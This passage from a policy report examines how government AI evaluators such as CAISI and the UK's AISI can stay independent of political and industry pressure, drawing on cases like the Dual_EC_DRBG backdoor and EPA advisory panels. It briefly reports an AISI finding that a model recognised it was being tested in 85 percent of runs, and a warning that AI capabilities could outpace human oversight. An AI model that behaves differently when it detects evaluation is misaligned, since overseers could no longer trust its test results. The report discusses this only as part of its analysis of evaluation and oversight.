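Ritchie also took the matter to Congress. Customers and distributors wrote to their representatives, and more than two dozen senators raised the case with the Bureau. In the summer of 1952, the Bureau compared treated and untreated batteries again, with Ritchie present, and again found no benefit. That December, MIT researchers who had tested the additive for a Senate committee reported that it had some effects on battery cells. Ritchie's supporters treated this as vindication, although a chemical effect in a cell doesn't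 show that a car battery will last longer.

In February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's work, issued a fraud order that stopped the company from doing business by mail. President Eisenhower had taken office a month earlier. His commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, got the order suspended, and in late March the department asked the Bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks told senators that the Bureau had not been objective enough because its scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place".

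Scientific societies protested, and newspapers reported that hundreds of the Bureau's staff were ready to leave. On 17 April Weeks announced that Astin would stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests, and in August he made the reinstatement permanent. That fall the academy's committee praised the quality of the Bureau's work and found the evidence sufficient to support the Bureau's position that AD-X2 had no merit.

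An auditor at the time would have had two innocent explanations. The first was a routine change of personnel, since Astin had become director under President Truman and new administrations often replace their predecessors' appointees. That is hard to reconcile with Weeks's public attack on the Bureau's judgment of a commercial product. The second was an honest scientific disagreement, which the MIT results made plausible until the academy had looked at all the data.

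Nobody showed that the Bureau had altered a result. Its staff had finished their tests before the department asked Astin to resign, so the pressure could affect only what the Bureau did next. Although the Bureau was right, the legal action against Ritchie's company failed. The Post Office withdrew its fraud order for good in August 1953, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its own case in 1956.

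### The jobs figures of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump ordered the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, to be fired the same day. He wrote that the numbers had been rigged to make Republicans and himself look bad, and accused her of faking figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. He offered no evidence. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, defended the dismissal by pointing to the size of the revisions and said the president wanted his own people there to make the numbers more transparent and reliable.

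William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the accusation groundless and explained that the commissioner has no part in producing the estimates and sees them only when staff have finished. Other statisticians pointed out that revisions are routine, because the bureau publishes its first estimate before many employers have answered its survey. The bureau had also announced in August 2024, when Harris was already the candidate, that it had probably overcounted jobs by 818,000, which an official faking figures to help her would have been unlikely to publish.

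The 2025 revisions were unusually large, so it was reasonable to ask for an explanation. The next report gave some evidence on whether McEntarfer had been responsible. The bureau revised its June figure down again under an acting commissioner, from a gain of 14,000 jobs to a loss of 13,000.

Outsiders could answer the accusation within days because the bureau publishes its methods, its past revisions and a calendar of release dates. Government AI evaluators publish much less. If a president accused CAISSI of rigging a score on an unpublished test, outsiders could not disprove a false accusation or expose a score that really was rigged.

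### CAISSI's leadership in 2026

CAISI's director lost the job in April 2026, within days of being hired. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also been the center's acting director since then, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

The center's reporting line was changing at the same time. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center. He had reportedly invited them six months earlier, around the time of the April dismissal. The three CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials said informal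 reporting to the White House had begun by November.

Each of these events could have an innocent explanation. A director may leave within days because of a vetting problem or a personal conflict, and Fall may have wanted another job. Acting heads are common in Washington. The White House said it moved the three officials because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly. This is plausible, since the June executive order had given parts of the work to several agencies that needed to agree on a process.

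An informal reporting line is harder to audit than a formal one, even if everybody involved behaves well. A formal transfer produces a memorandum that sets out who may give orders about what, but an informal one may produce only phone calls and meetings, so an auditor can't tell whether an official asked for a briefing or for a different conclusion. The simplest remedy is a contact log in which the center's staff record every conversation with the White House about an unpublished finding, who took part, and what changed afterwards.

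Some people welcome the change because being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, an argument included in the Associated Press story on ABC News. The center is short of both. Britain's AISI offers some support for this view, since it has had the attention of successive prime ministers and a much larger budget. But money that depends on the president's interest can disappear when a finding embarrasses the president. Congress could raise the center's budget instead, and OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

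The critics interviewed by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Officials told the center to pause its public reports, which is solid evidence of muting. There is no public evidence that they altered findings. Neither the former officials nor the members of Congress who have questioned the center have described a changed score, a rewritten conclusion or an order to produce one. The departures and the reporting line are evidence of risk. They show that a White House official who wanted to change a finding would meet little resistance, because an acting director with another job to protect is poorly placed to refuse.

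The best place to look for an actual change is CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI was testing the model around the time its director was dismissed, and it published the results in May under new leadership. An auditor could ask for every draft and see whether the weighting, the comparison models or the "eight months" figure changed after the new director arrived. Outsiders can also rerun the public tests on DeepSeek's open weights. If their scores match CAISI's, nobody falsified those scores.

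No such check is possible for the choice of models. CAISI's main published evaluations since the autumn of 2025 have all been of Chinese models, with American ones used for comparison. In 2024, under its old name, the center published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Political pressure could explain the change, but so could the administration's AI plan, which openly told the center to study Chinese models, or those models' open weights, which make them easier to test. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor needs a list of every test the center ran, including unpublished ones. If the center tested American models just as often and left out only those results, the selection happened when it decided what to publish.

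### AISI's legal footing

No act of Parliament created AISI, so ministers can move, rename or close it without a vote. They moved it to the Cabinet Office this way in July 2026. At the end of November, the website where de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* still described AISI as part of DSIT, which no longer existed. That is most likely an oversight, but no statute settles where AISI belongs or what it must do.

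The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that DSIT intended to change this by turning AISI into an arm's-length body, a public organization that ministers fund but do not run day to day. No law making that change has followed. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation.

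When ministers renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they also changed its remit. The government announced that it would concentrate on crime and national security, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration was hostile to government work on both subjects, and Britain wanted good relations with it. An auditor should also consider the official reason, that a small organization does better work on fewer subjects. AISI did not stop all its research on harm to society, and has since published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. A list of the projects that AISI ended in the months after February 2025, with the reason for each, would show whether scientists or ministers chose what to drop.

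AISI's closeness to ministers extends to its staff. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, AISI's new vice-chair, would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. An adviser who knows the test results can give better advice, but someone who has advised the government to adopt a policy may find it awkward to publish a result that undermines it. Leung could deal with this by taking no part in decisions about whether to publish findings that bear on her advice.

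### What AISI owes to developers

Ten days after the change of name, a minister told Parliament that AISI's work was rooted in the strength of its partnerships with the leading AI companies (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The description was accurate, and those partnerships can create pressure without a politician's involvement. A company that dislikes a report can be slow to provide its next model, so AISI's managers have a reason to soften the report before anyone asks them to.

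AISI has known since its first year that companies can refuse to give it access to their models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models, and called on the next government to name any developers that had refused. The institute would have lost some goodwill by naming them, but because it didn't, readers couldn't tell which models it had never seen. The US government can also block access, as it did for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted.

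An auditor could look for differences in how AISI treats companies that cooperate and companies that don't, by comparing the wording of its reports on models with similar scores, or by checking how long each company had to comment on a draft and what changed as a result. A developer may have good reason to ask for a cut, such as to protect a trade secret or withhold a working attack. But cuts can also be disputed. According to the transcript in his *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. An evaluator should mark every cut a company requested, so that readers at least know where the gaps are.

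Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had examined AISI's position two weeks earlier in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report calls AISI's work invaluable but warns that, as long as cooperation is voluntary, a company can release a model that AISI has never seen, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when AISI disagrees with its view of a model. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to access models and of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

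A legal right of access would remove AISI's main reason to keep companies happy, but it would not reduce pressure from ministers. None of the committee's ten headings concerns AISI's independence from ministers. The committee also wants the government to make the final decisions about acceptable risk and answer to Parliament for them. That is sensible as long as Parliament can see what AISI told the government before each decision.

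MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarizes a July report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI. The report proposes a new, dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. It credits AISI with world-class technical ability but finds it disconnected from regulatory action. AISI would be more independent if the regulator obtained models on its behalf, because it would no longer have to bargain for them. But its findings would then carry legal consequences, so companies would have more to gain from influencing them.

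### The letter of 29 November

The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter dated Sunday 29 November. The next day, Burnham read two passages to a Commons committee, and that afternoon he published the whole letter. The institute warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham used the occasion to announce four principles for AI, which he plans to pursue during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

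AISI had good access to the prime minister. Its warning reached him within a day, and the public could read it in full a day later. The timing also suited Burnham. AISI published a *Technical primer* on the same subject the same day, so somebody had evidently planned the release. An auditor would want to know whether the prime minister's office asked for the letter, and whether it saw or edited a draft. The innocent explanation is strong, since officials prepare a prime minister for a hearing by collecting advice in advance.

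The wording is somewhat reassuring, because the passages Burnham quoted include the phrase "highly uncertain", which an official who wanted only a justification for a new policy would probably have cut. The primer also says that people still set research priorities and that there are reasons progress could slow. Burnham's own commentary was less cautious. After reading the passage on AI that builds better AI without human involvement, he told the committee that this prospect seemed to have come a lot closer in recent months. Because the letter is public, readers can separate his judgment from AISI's.

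Some of the letter's evidence comes from the companies. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on the letter, Anthropic reported that AI models lead 26 percent of its research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The letter also includes a result from AISI's own tests, in which GPT-6.2 Astra recognized that it was being tested in 85 percent of runs. AISI can defend its own figure by producing transcripts, but not Anthropic's, which depends on what the company means by "lead". A government evaluator gives a company's figure authority by repeating it, so the evaluator should state whether it checked the figure.

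The letter shows that AISI is willing to alarm the companies' customers and regulators even though it depends on the companies. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because Burnham told the committee that people at the leading laboratories had been asking for intervention. A better test will come when AISI has a finding that neither the government nor the companies want published.

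### Separating safety from promotion

Officials can bias a message without anyone falsifying a result. This happened in Britain with the cattle disease BSE, and the country later restructured that area of government science. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the prosperity of farming and the safety of food. As BSE spread, ministers repeatedly assured the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal brain disease in people. A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. The inquiry found that the government had believed the risk to people was remote and had been so anxious to avoid alarm that its campaign of reassurance misled the public.

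Parliament set up the Food Standards Agency in response. It opened in April 2000 as a government department run by a board rather than a minister. The board makes most of its decisions in public, and the agency answers to Parliament through health ministers rather than agriculture ministers. The reform separated food safety from the promotion of farming. People sometimes cite the agency as a case for separating testing from regulation, but it does both.

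The Cabinet Office now has a conflict of interest, because it is responsible both for AISI and for spreading AI through the public sector. The Commerce Department has had a similar conflict over CAISI from the start, because the department exists to help American business. Weeks's complaint about the marketplace shows how a commerce secretary may view a laboratory that finds fault with a product.

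It is harder to say whether testing should also be separate from regulation. An evaluator that can block a model has an interest in defending its past decisions, and companies tell a regulator less than they tell a partner. But a tester without powers may find a danger and be unable to stop the company from releasing the model, which worries the Ada Lovelace Institute. A reasonable arrangement would give a regulator the power to demand models and stop releases, and have a separate institute run the tests. If the institute could publish its findings before the regulator decides, anyone could see when the regulator had ignored them.

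A government can still take responsibilities away from an agency established by statute. In 2010 a new British government moved nutrition policy in England from the Food Standards Agency to the health department, but it had to do so openly, and the agency kept its legal duties on safety.

### Fixed terms after *Slaughter*

A fixed term is meant to let a director publish an unwelcome finding without losing the job, but it works only if the director is hard to dismiss before the term ends. By law, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics serves four years "unless sooner removed", and McEntarfer had served about a year and a half when she was fired.

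For most of the twentieth century, Congress could write stronger protection than that. The 1914 law that created the Federal Trade Commission let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of these. The Supreme Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter*, reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, writes that the Court has rejected the whole idea of independent agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others.

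Congress could still give CAISSI's director a five-year term, but it probably could not stop a president from ending the term early. There is an argument for an exception because the center only tests and advises and issues no orders, but it would be unwise to design an institution that depends on winning that argument. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss members of an AI commission only for good cause, but acknowledges that nobody could enforce the promise.

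Congress could instead require the president to explain a dismissal. The law on inspectors general already requires 30 days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving that notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again. So a notice rule does not protect the official, but it lets an auditor check the stated reasons or record that the required notice is missing.

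The *Slaughter* decision does not apply in Britain, where Parliament can protect any official from dismissal. The head of the National Audit Office, for example, serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only by a vote of both houses. Ten years is too long for the director of an AI laboratory, whose technical knowledge may be out of date in three, and strong protection also makes it hard to remove someone who is bad at the job. A single term of four or five years, with dismissal only for published reasons, would be a fair compromise for AISI.

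### A right to publish

A director who can't be dismissed may still need a minister's permission to release a report. The Food Standards Act 1999 addressed this by letting the Food Standards Agency publish its advice to ministers. The agency must weigh the public interest against any need for confidentiality, but the agency, not the minister, makes that judgment. AISI has no such legal power, so Burnham could have withheld its November letter instead of releasing it.

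For a state evaluator, the right would have to allow some secrecy. The law could require the evaluator to publish at least a summary of every dangerous-capability finding within, say, 90 days. A minister could still withhold a finding, but only by signing an order that states the grounds and an expiry date. The order would be public unless a judge agreed to seal it.

Release dates also need a rule, since an official can bury a report by choosing the day it comes out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its calendar long in advance, so a missed date is obvious. AISI and CAISI can't set dates that far ahead for tests that depend on when a company finishes a model, but they could commit to publishing at a fixed interval after the model's release, such as 30 days. An auditor could then easily see when a report was late and ask what happened during the delay.

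## Outside review panels and what makes them work

A legal right to publish protects findings that ministers would rather suppress, but it also protects mistaken ones. To catch mistakes, an agency can submit its work to a review panel of outside experts, who judge its science. A good panel can also vindicate an agency that is right, as the National Academy of Sciences' committee did in the AD-X2 dispute.

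Decisions made before a panel meets affect what it can find. One is who appoints the members. Suppose a government wants outsiders to review the finding that Model K took control of 24 of 40 simulated networks, and 8 of the 32 experts qualified to judge the test doubt its method. A panel of seven drawn at random from the 32 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one doubter. If the evaluator picks the seven, the panel may include none, even when nobody is trying to rig it, because people tend to invite colleagues they know.

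The government also has to decide what to ask the panel. If it asks only whether the team followed its written procedure, the panel can truthfully answer yes even if the networks were nothing like real ones. The panel has to examine the networks too if it is asked whether the evidence supports the published claim.

It is just as important that panel members can choose which transcripts they read. Suppose the model copied a published solution in 3 of its 24 successes. If panel members pick 10 of those 24 transcripts at random, they have an 82 percent chance of seeing at least one of the three. The chance could be zero if the evaluator picks the transcripts.

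The remaining decisions are whether the panel publishes its findings and whether the evaluator must respond to them. Outsiders learn nothing from a panel that reports only to the evaluator, and an evaluator with no duty to respond can ignore criticism. The evaluator may have good reasons to reject some of the advice, but it should have to put those reasons in writing.

### A random-number standard with a back door

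Encryption programs need random numbers to make secret keys. They usually get these numbers from a generator, a procedure that uses a secret internal number to produce output that looks random. Anyone who learns the internal number can predict the keys and read the messages. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

Dual_EC_DRBG relies on two public constants, P and Q. At each step it multiplies a secret number by Q to make the output and by P to make its next internal number. Suppose, in ordinary arithmetic, that Q is 7, P is 21 and the secret number is 5. The output is 35 and the next internal number is 105. Someone who knows that P is three times Q can multiply the output by 3, get 105, and predict all later output.

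With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the 3 by dividing 21 by 7. But P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying is easy and reversing the multiplication is impractical, as far as anyone outside the NSA knows. Only someone who had built one constant from the other would know the multiplier. The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, but this barely helps because an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

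In August 2007, Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated the attack at a cryptography conference in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They noted that the standard did not explain where Q came from. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, brought the problem to a wider audience that November. He explained that an attacker with the secret multiplier would need only 32 bytes of output, and that NIST could not prove that nobody had it. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

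NIST changed its position only after newspapers reported in September 2013 on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA program to put weaknesses into commercial encryption and to influence standards. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST then strongly advised against using the algorithm, removed it from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final version in June 2015. The warning about the algorithm was correct and had been public for six years before the Snowden reports, but nobody had the power to make NIST investigate it.

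### Seven experts without the source documents

NIST's director also asked the agency's standing advisory body, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to organize an outside review. The committee recruited seven people, including Ron Rivest of MIT, Edward Felten of Princeton, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, and executives from Google, Microsoft and Visa. They received their instructions on 24 April 2014 and met with NIST staff for one full day in May. Their reports appeared in July as part of the committee's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

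Federal law on advisory committees prevented the seven experts from writing a joint report, so each signed a separate one. This was useful because readers can see where the experts disagreed. Vint Cerf of Google wrote that the panel had completely open access to any documents it requested, and that NIST was probably too hard on itself. Preneel and Ellen Richey of Visa wrote that they had not seen the original documents. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but wrote that he had too little information to tell whether it had been complicit. In its summary, the parent committee praised NIST as "forthcoming, open, and transparent" but did not mention that some of the experts had not seen the original documents.

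The documents were missing because NIST could not hand them over until officials had cleared them for public release, and the NSA was clearing its own correspondence with NIST. NIST could show uncleared papers to the four members of the parent committee who supervised the review, because they counted as temporary government employees. Those four were a microbiologist and executives from Qualcomm, Intel and Lockheed Martin. The cryptographers, who could have used the papers best, were not temporary employees and so could not see them before they were cleared.

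The instructions also excluded the NSA's procedures from the review, and the NSA sent nobody to the meeting in May. The panel could therefore study why NIST had trusted the NSA, but not what the NSA had done. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had built a back door, and Rivest thought it almost certain, but both relied on the mathematics and the leaked documents.

Even so, the panel learned a lot in a few weeks. Researchers had shown in 2006 that the generator's output was slightly biased. NIST could have fixed this by discarding more bits of each output, which would also have closed the back door. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST had no elliptic curve specialist at the time and accepted its word. Preneel reported that when NIST staff asked in 2004 where the constants came from, they learned that the NSA had said not to discuss it.

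NIST's staff told the panel that they had asked whether they thought there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one. An auditor of a state evaluator should likewise ask whether an official could have altered a finding without leaving a record, even if staff sincerely believe that no official did.

The case is especially relevant to CAISI, which is part of NIST. NIST deferred to the NSA because the NSA knew more, and weak standards could benefit the NSA's intelligence mission. CAISI has a small budget, and the June 2026 executive order lets the NSA's director decide which models the government covers. The NSA may again have an interest that conflicts with an accurate public finding, such as keeping quiet about a model that is useful for its own operations.

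### What NIST changed

NIST (2015) answered the recommendations in writing, so readers can see its answers and dispute them. It put an additional $6 million into cryptography and related work, began a review of its agreement with the NSA, and promised to disclose comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it. It rejected some of the advice. Felten had asked it to consider reopening its approval of two encryption methods designed by the NSA, and NIST replied that it knew of no analysis that cast doubt on their security.

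The permanent rules followed in March 2016. NIST (2016) committed to publicly acknowledging every contribution from another agency that significantly affects a standard, answering public comments on drafts, and reviewing the rules at least every five years. NIST makes the final decision. When the law prevents it from publishing a comment that affected a standard, it must make every effort to provide a meaningful summary.

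These rules apply only to cryptographic standards, not to CAISI's tests of AI models. CAISI could adopt the most useful rule without a new law, by listing in each report what the NSA, the White House or any other agency contributed. NIST's appeals process would be a less helpful model because it considers only whether NIST followed its procedure. Showing that a standard is technically wrong would not be grounds for appeal.

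### Fourteen years on formaldehyde

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses how dangerous chemicals are, and regulators use its assessments to set limits. In June 2010 it published a draft assessment of formaldehyde, which is found in building materials, car exhaust and cigarette smoke. The draft linked formaldehyde to several cancers, including leukemia. EPA had agreed to an outside review in December 2009, after Senator David Vitter of Louisiana held up the confirmation of its research chief.

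A committee of the National Research Council, which carried out studies for the National Academies, published *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Draft IRIS Assessment of Formaldehyde* in 2011. The draft was about 1,000 pages long, but the committee found little in it about how EPA had chosen and weighed the evidence. EPA assumed in some passages that inhaled formaldehyde stays in the nose and throat, and in others that it spreads through the body. EPA had also relied on an asthma study that had probably counted young children's wheezing infections as asthma.

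The committee agreed with EPA that formaldehyde causes cancers of the nose and upper throat. It was more critical of the case for leukemia, where the draft speculated, without good experimental support, about how the chemical might affect bone marrow. The committee was not asked to do its own assessment, so it ran no literature search, proposed no safe level, and could not tell EPA what the right answer was where it found the reasoning inadequate.

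The committee also noted that other panels had been reporting similar problems in EPA's assessments of other chemicals for a decade. EPA had still not fixed the cause. The National Research Council's *A Roadmap for Revision* (2011) pointed out that EPA's latest reform plan had one step for writing a draft and six for reviewing it. It recommended better drafting instead, with a documented search for studies, a standard form for judging each one, and tables in place of long descriptions. A state evaluator could make the same mistake by adding layers of approval to a report based on transcripts that nobody had read properly.

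Congress then instructed EPA to adopt the recommendations, and Academies reviews in 2014 and 2018 found substantial progress. The formaldehyde assessment itself stalled. The committee had advised EPA not to delay it while reforming the whole program, but EPA took years to revise the assessment, suspended it in 2018 and resumed work in 2021. The 2011 criticisms remained useful to opponents. The American Chemistry Council (2022), which represents manufacturers, cited them again in a letter to EPA about the next Academies review.

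That review, published in 2023, found that EPA had followed the earlier advice and that the evidence supported its conclusions. EPA finished the assessment in August 2024, still concluding that formaldehyde causes leukemia. The 2011 committee had been right that the draft was badly argued, but EPA's main conclusion did not change. An auditor who finds that an evaluator documented a finding poorly should report that without implying that the finding is false.

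A fourteen-year review would be useless for an AI model. Even the cryptography review took 81 days from its instructions to its final report. At the pace AISI has measured, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about half in that time. An evaluator therefore needs a quick review, perhaps three weeks long, of any finding that could lead to restrictions, and a slower review of its methods every year or two. If the quick review runs out of time, the government can act on the provisional finding and publish the panel's doubts alongside it.

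### The clean-air committee

A panel established by law is harder to ignore than one an agency sets up for a single occasion. For example, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to have an independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 1977. Its seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. The committee must review the national limits on common air pollutants every five years. If EPA proposes a limit that differs in an important way from the committee's advice, it must explain why. However, the law lets EPA's administrator choose the members.

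Seven people cannot cover every relevant field, so EPA used to appoint a larger panel of specialists to help review each pollutant. In October 2018 the acting administrator, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded the panel on particle pollution, the fine soot and dust that penetrates deep into the lungs. EPA said this would streamline the review, which was due in 2020. That explanation had some basis, since EPA had often missed its five-year deadlines. But none of the seven remaining members was an epidemiologist, and in April 2019 they told Wheeler that they needed more expertise. He gave them a pool of consultants who answered written questions, which is a poor substitute for specialists who can argue with one another and with the committee.

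Twenty members of the disbanded panel did the review anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted their meeting near Washington in October 2019. They followed EPA's usual procedure as closely as they could, heard public comments, and sent the agency a report. They recommended lowering the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to between 8 and 10, and later published their case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most members of the official committee favored keeping 12, and EPA kept it in December 2020.

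The former members could work without EPA because EPA's draft analysis and most of the research behind it were public. Outsiders could not review the NSA's classified benchmark this way, however expert they were. Sponsorship by an advocacy group also gave critics a reason to dismiss the panel. The scientists partly countered this by publishing their reasoning in full.

EPA had already changed who could serve on its advisory committees. In October 2017, Administrator Scott Pruitt barred anyone who held an EPA research grant, arguing that people who depend on an agency's money cannot judge it independently. This is a reasonable concern, and it would apply to researchers with AISI grants too. But the ban, which removed many academic specialists in air pollution, exempted state and tribal agencies with EPA grants and placed no similar restriction on scientists who worked for the industries EPA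 regulates.

Two federal courts ruled against the ban in 2020. The appeals court in Washington found that EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier position that the existing ethics rules were sufficient. The decision established only that EPA had to give proper reasons, not that agency grants are harmless or that EPA could never restrict them. EPA did not appeal.

In March 2021 a new administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee. He said he was restoring scientific integrity, and he invited the dismissed members to reapply. Most members of his new committee recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and in 2024 EPA set it at 9. In January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, EPA dismissed the committee again, saying the previous administration had politicized it.

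New studies came out between 2019 and 2022, so the change in advice was not due only to the change in members. But the disbanded panel had reached the same range in 2019 from the older evidence. Congress had made the committee permanent and required EPA to respond to its advice with an explanation, but an administrator could still choose its members. Staggered terms would make that harder, because each administrator could then replace only a few members a year.

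### Who knows enough and has nothing to gain

AI panels are also prone to conflicts of interest, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them or did until recently. An employee of Model K's developer has a reason to find the test exaggerated, while a rival's employee has a reason to find it sound, or to worry that it will be used on the rival's next model. Former employees may still own shares.

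*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for private auditors of AI companies that would also suit a panel. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait for a cooling-off period before moving between industry and auditing, in either direction. But knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly, so after a two-year wait a former developer may be free of conflicts but unfamiliar with how people get the best out of current models. Brundage himself worked at OpenAI until 2024, and it would be strange to exclude people like him from advising at all.

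US law generally bars government advisers from matters in which they have a financial interest, but an agency can grant a member of an advisory committee a waiver if its need for that person outweighs the conflict. A government evaluator should not grant waivers for reviews of its own work, since it could use them to appoint sympathetic reviewers. Whoever appoints the panel should grant any waivers and publish the reasons.

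Much of the work doesn't require anyone from a developer. A statistician can check the margins of error, a professional penetration tester can judge whether the 40 networks resemble real ones, and a virologist can judge a biology protocol. Inside knowledge matters most for judging elicitation and contamination. A sensible panel would give votes only to people without current ties to a developer and would question developers' staff as witnesses. It would get the staff's knowledge without letting them write the conclusion, and it could ask two rival companies the same question and compare the answers.

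Reviewers can also have conflicts of interest that aren't financial. One of the seven members of the cryptography panel was the chief operating officer of the American National Standards Institute, which accredits the committee that adopted Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST finished its own version. She was well placed to explain how such committees work, but the review also covered that committee's mistakes. Each member signed a separate report, so readers can consider her role when reading hers without discounting the other six.

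Someone independent also has to appoint the panel. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies, so that no company could choose its own. A neutral body could appoint panels in the same way, drawing members from a list of qualified people it keeps. But a federal clearinghouse would be an awkward choice for appointing CAISSI's reviewers. The Federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so the same president could influence both the evaluator and the body that picks its reviewers.

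The National Academies would be a better choice in the United States. They are private, they publish the names of proposed committee members for comment, and they send each report to outside reviewers before release. But they depend heavily on federal contracts, so Congress should pay for the review directly rather than through the Commerce Department. In Britain, the Royal Society, its national academy of sciences, could appoint a panel on AISI and report to Parliament.

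### What outside review AISI and CAISSI have

Both evaluators have had some outside advice, but advice on running an institute is different from a review of its findings.

| Source of outside review | What it covers | Has it published a review of a dangerous-capability finding? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's External Advisory Board | Advice and support for AISI's leaders | No known review |
| Journal and conference referees | Individual AISI research papers | Not of the findings in AISI's own reports |
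| METR's review of AISI's July 2026 incident | Transcripts of the affected cyber runs | No, the review is about an incident |
| NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology | NIST's policy, organization, budget and programs | No known review |
| National Academies panels | The quality of NIST's laboratories | No known review |

The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) named three members of its board: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the deputy national security adviser. Bengio could give independent scientific advice. The other two were government officials rather than outsiders, but they could judge whether a finding was useful because their organizations use AISI's results. AISI thanked the board for its support but did not describe any review of its tests.

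Referees gave AISI's *Science* study of chatbots and persuasion more demanding scrutiny. But referees usually work from the manuscript and any data submitted with it, and they seldom read thousands of transcripts. AISI released its best-known findings on biology and cyberattacks in its own reports and blog posts, which don't have to pass a journal's peer review.

METR's review comes closest to an outside check of AISI's raw evidence. It should help establish what Mythos 5 did and whether AISI handled the incident properly, but it won't show whether AISI's cyber ranges predict what a model could do to a real company.

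In the United States, Congress set up NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology in its present form in 1988, according to the committee's *2014 Annual Report* (2015). NIST's director appoints its members, and its remit is too broad for it to examine individual tests. The National Academies review the staff, equipment and research programs of NIST laboratories. The committee or the Academies could tell Congress that CAISI has too few statisticians, but they don't routinely check individual test scores.

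As far as the public record shows, no outside panel has examined a dangerous-capability finding by AISI or CAISI with access to the tasks and transcripts behind it. The visiting committee could set up such a panel for CAISI without new legislation, since it needed none to recruit the cryptography panel in 2014. This time the experts themselves should have the right to see the source documents, with clearances where necessary, and the review should cover contacts with the NSA and the White House. In Britain, a panel could start with AISI's finding that frontier models help non-experts write virus-recovery protocols. AISI has the protocols, the scoring rubric and the laboratory results, and a small group of cleared virologists and statisticians could probably review them in a few weeks.

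## Legal rights to see the evidence and have errors corrected

Only someone in authority can set up a review panel, but an outsider without that backing can still ask an evaluator for its records, ask it to correct a mistake, or complain to a regulator or public auditor. These rights are inexpensive to use, but many are hard to enforce.

### Requests for records

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
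|---|---|---|---|
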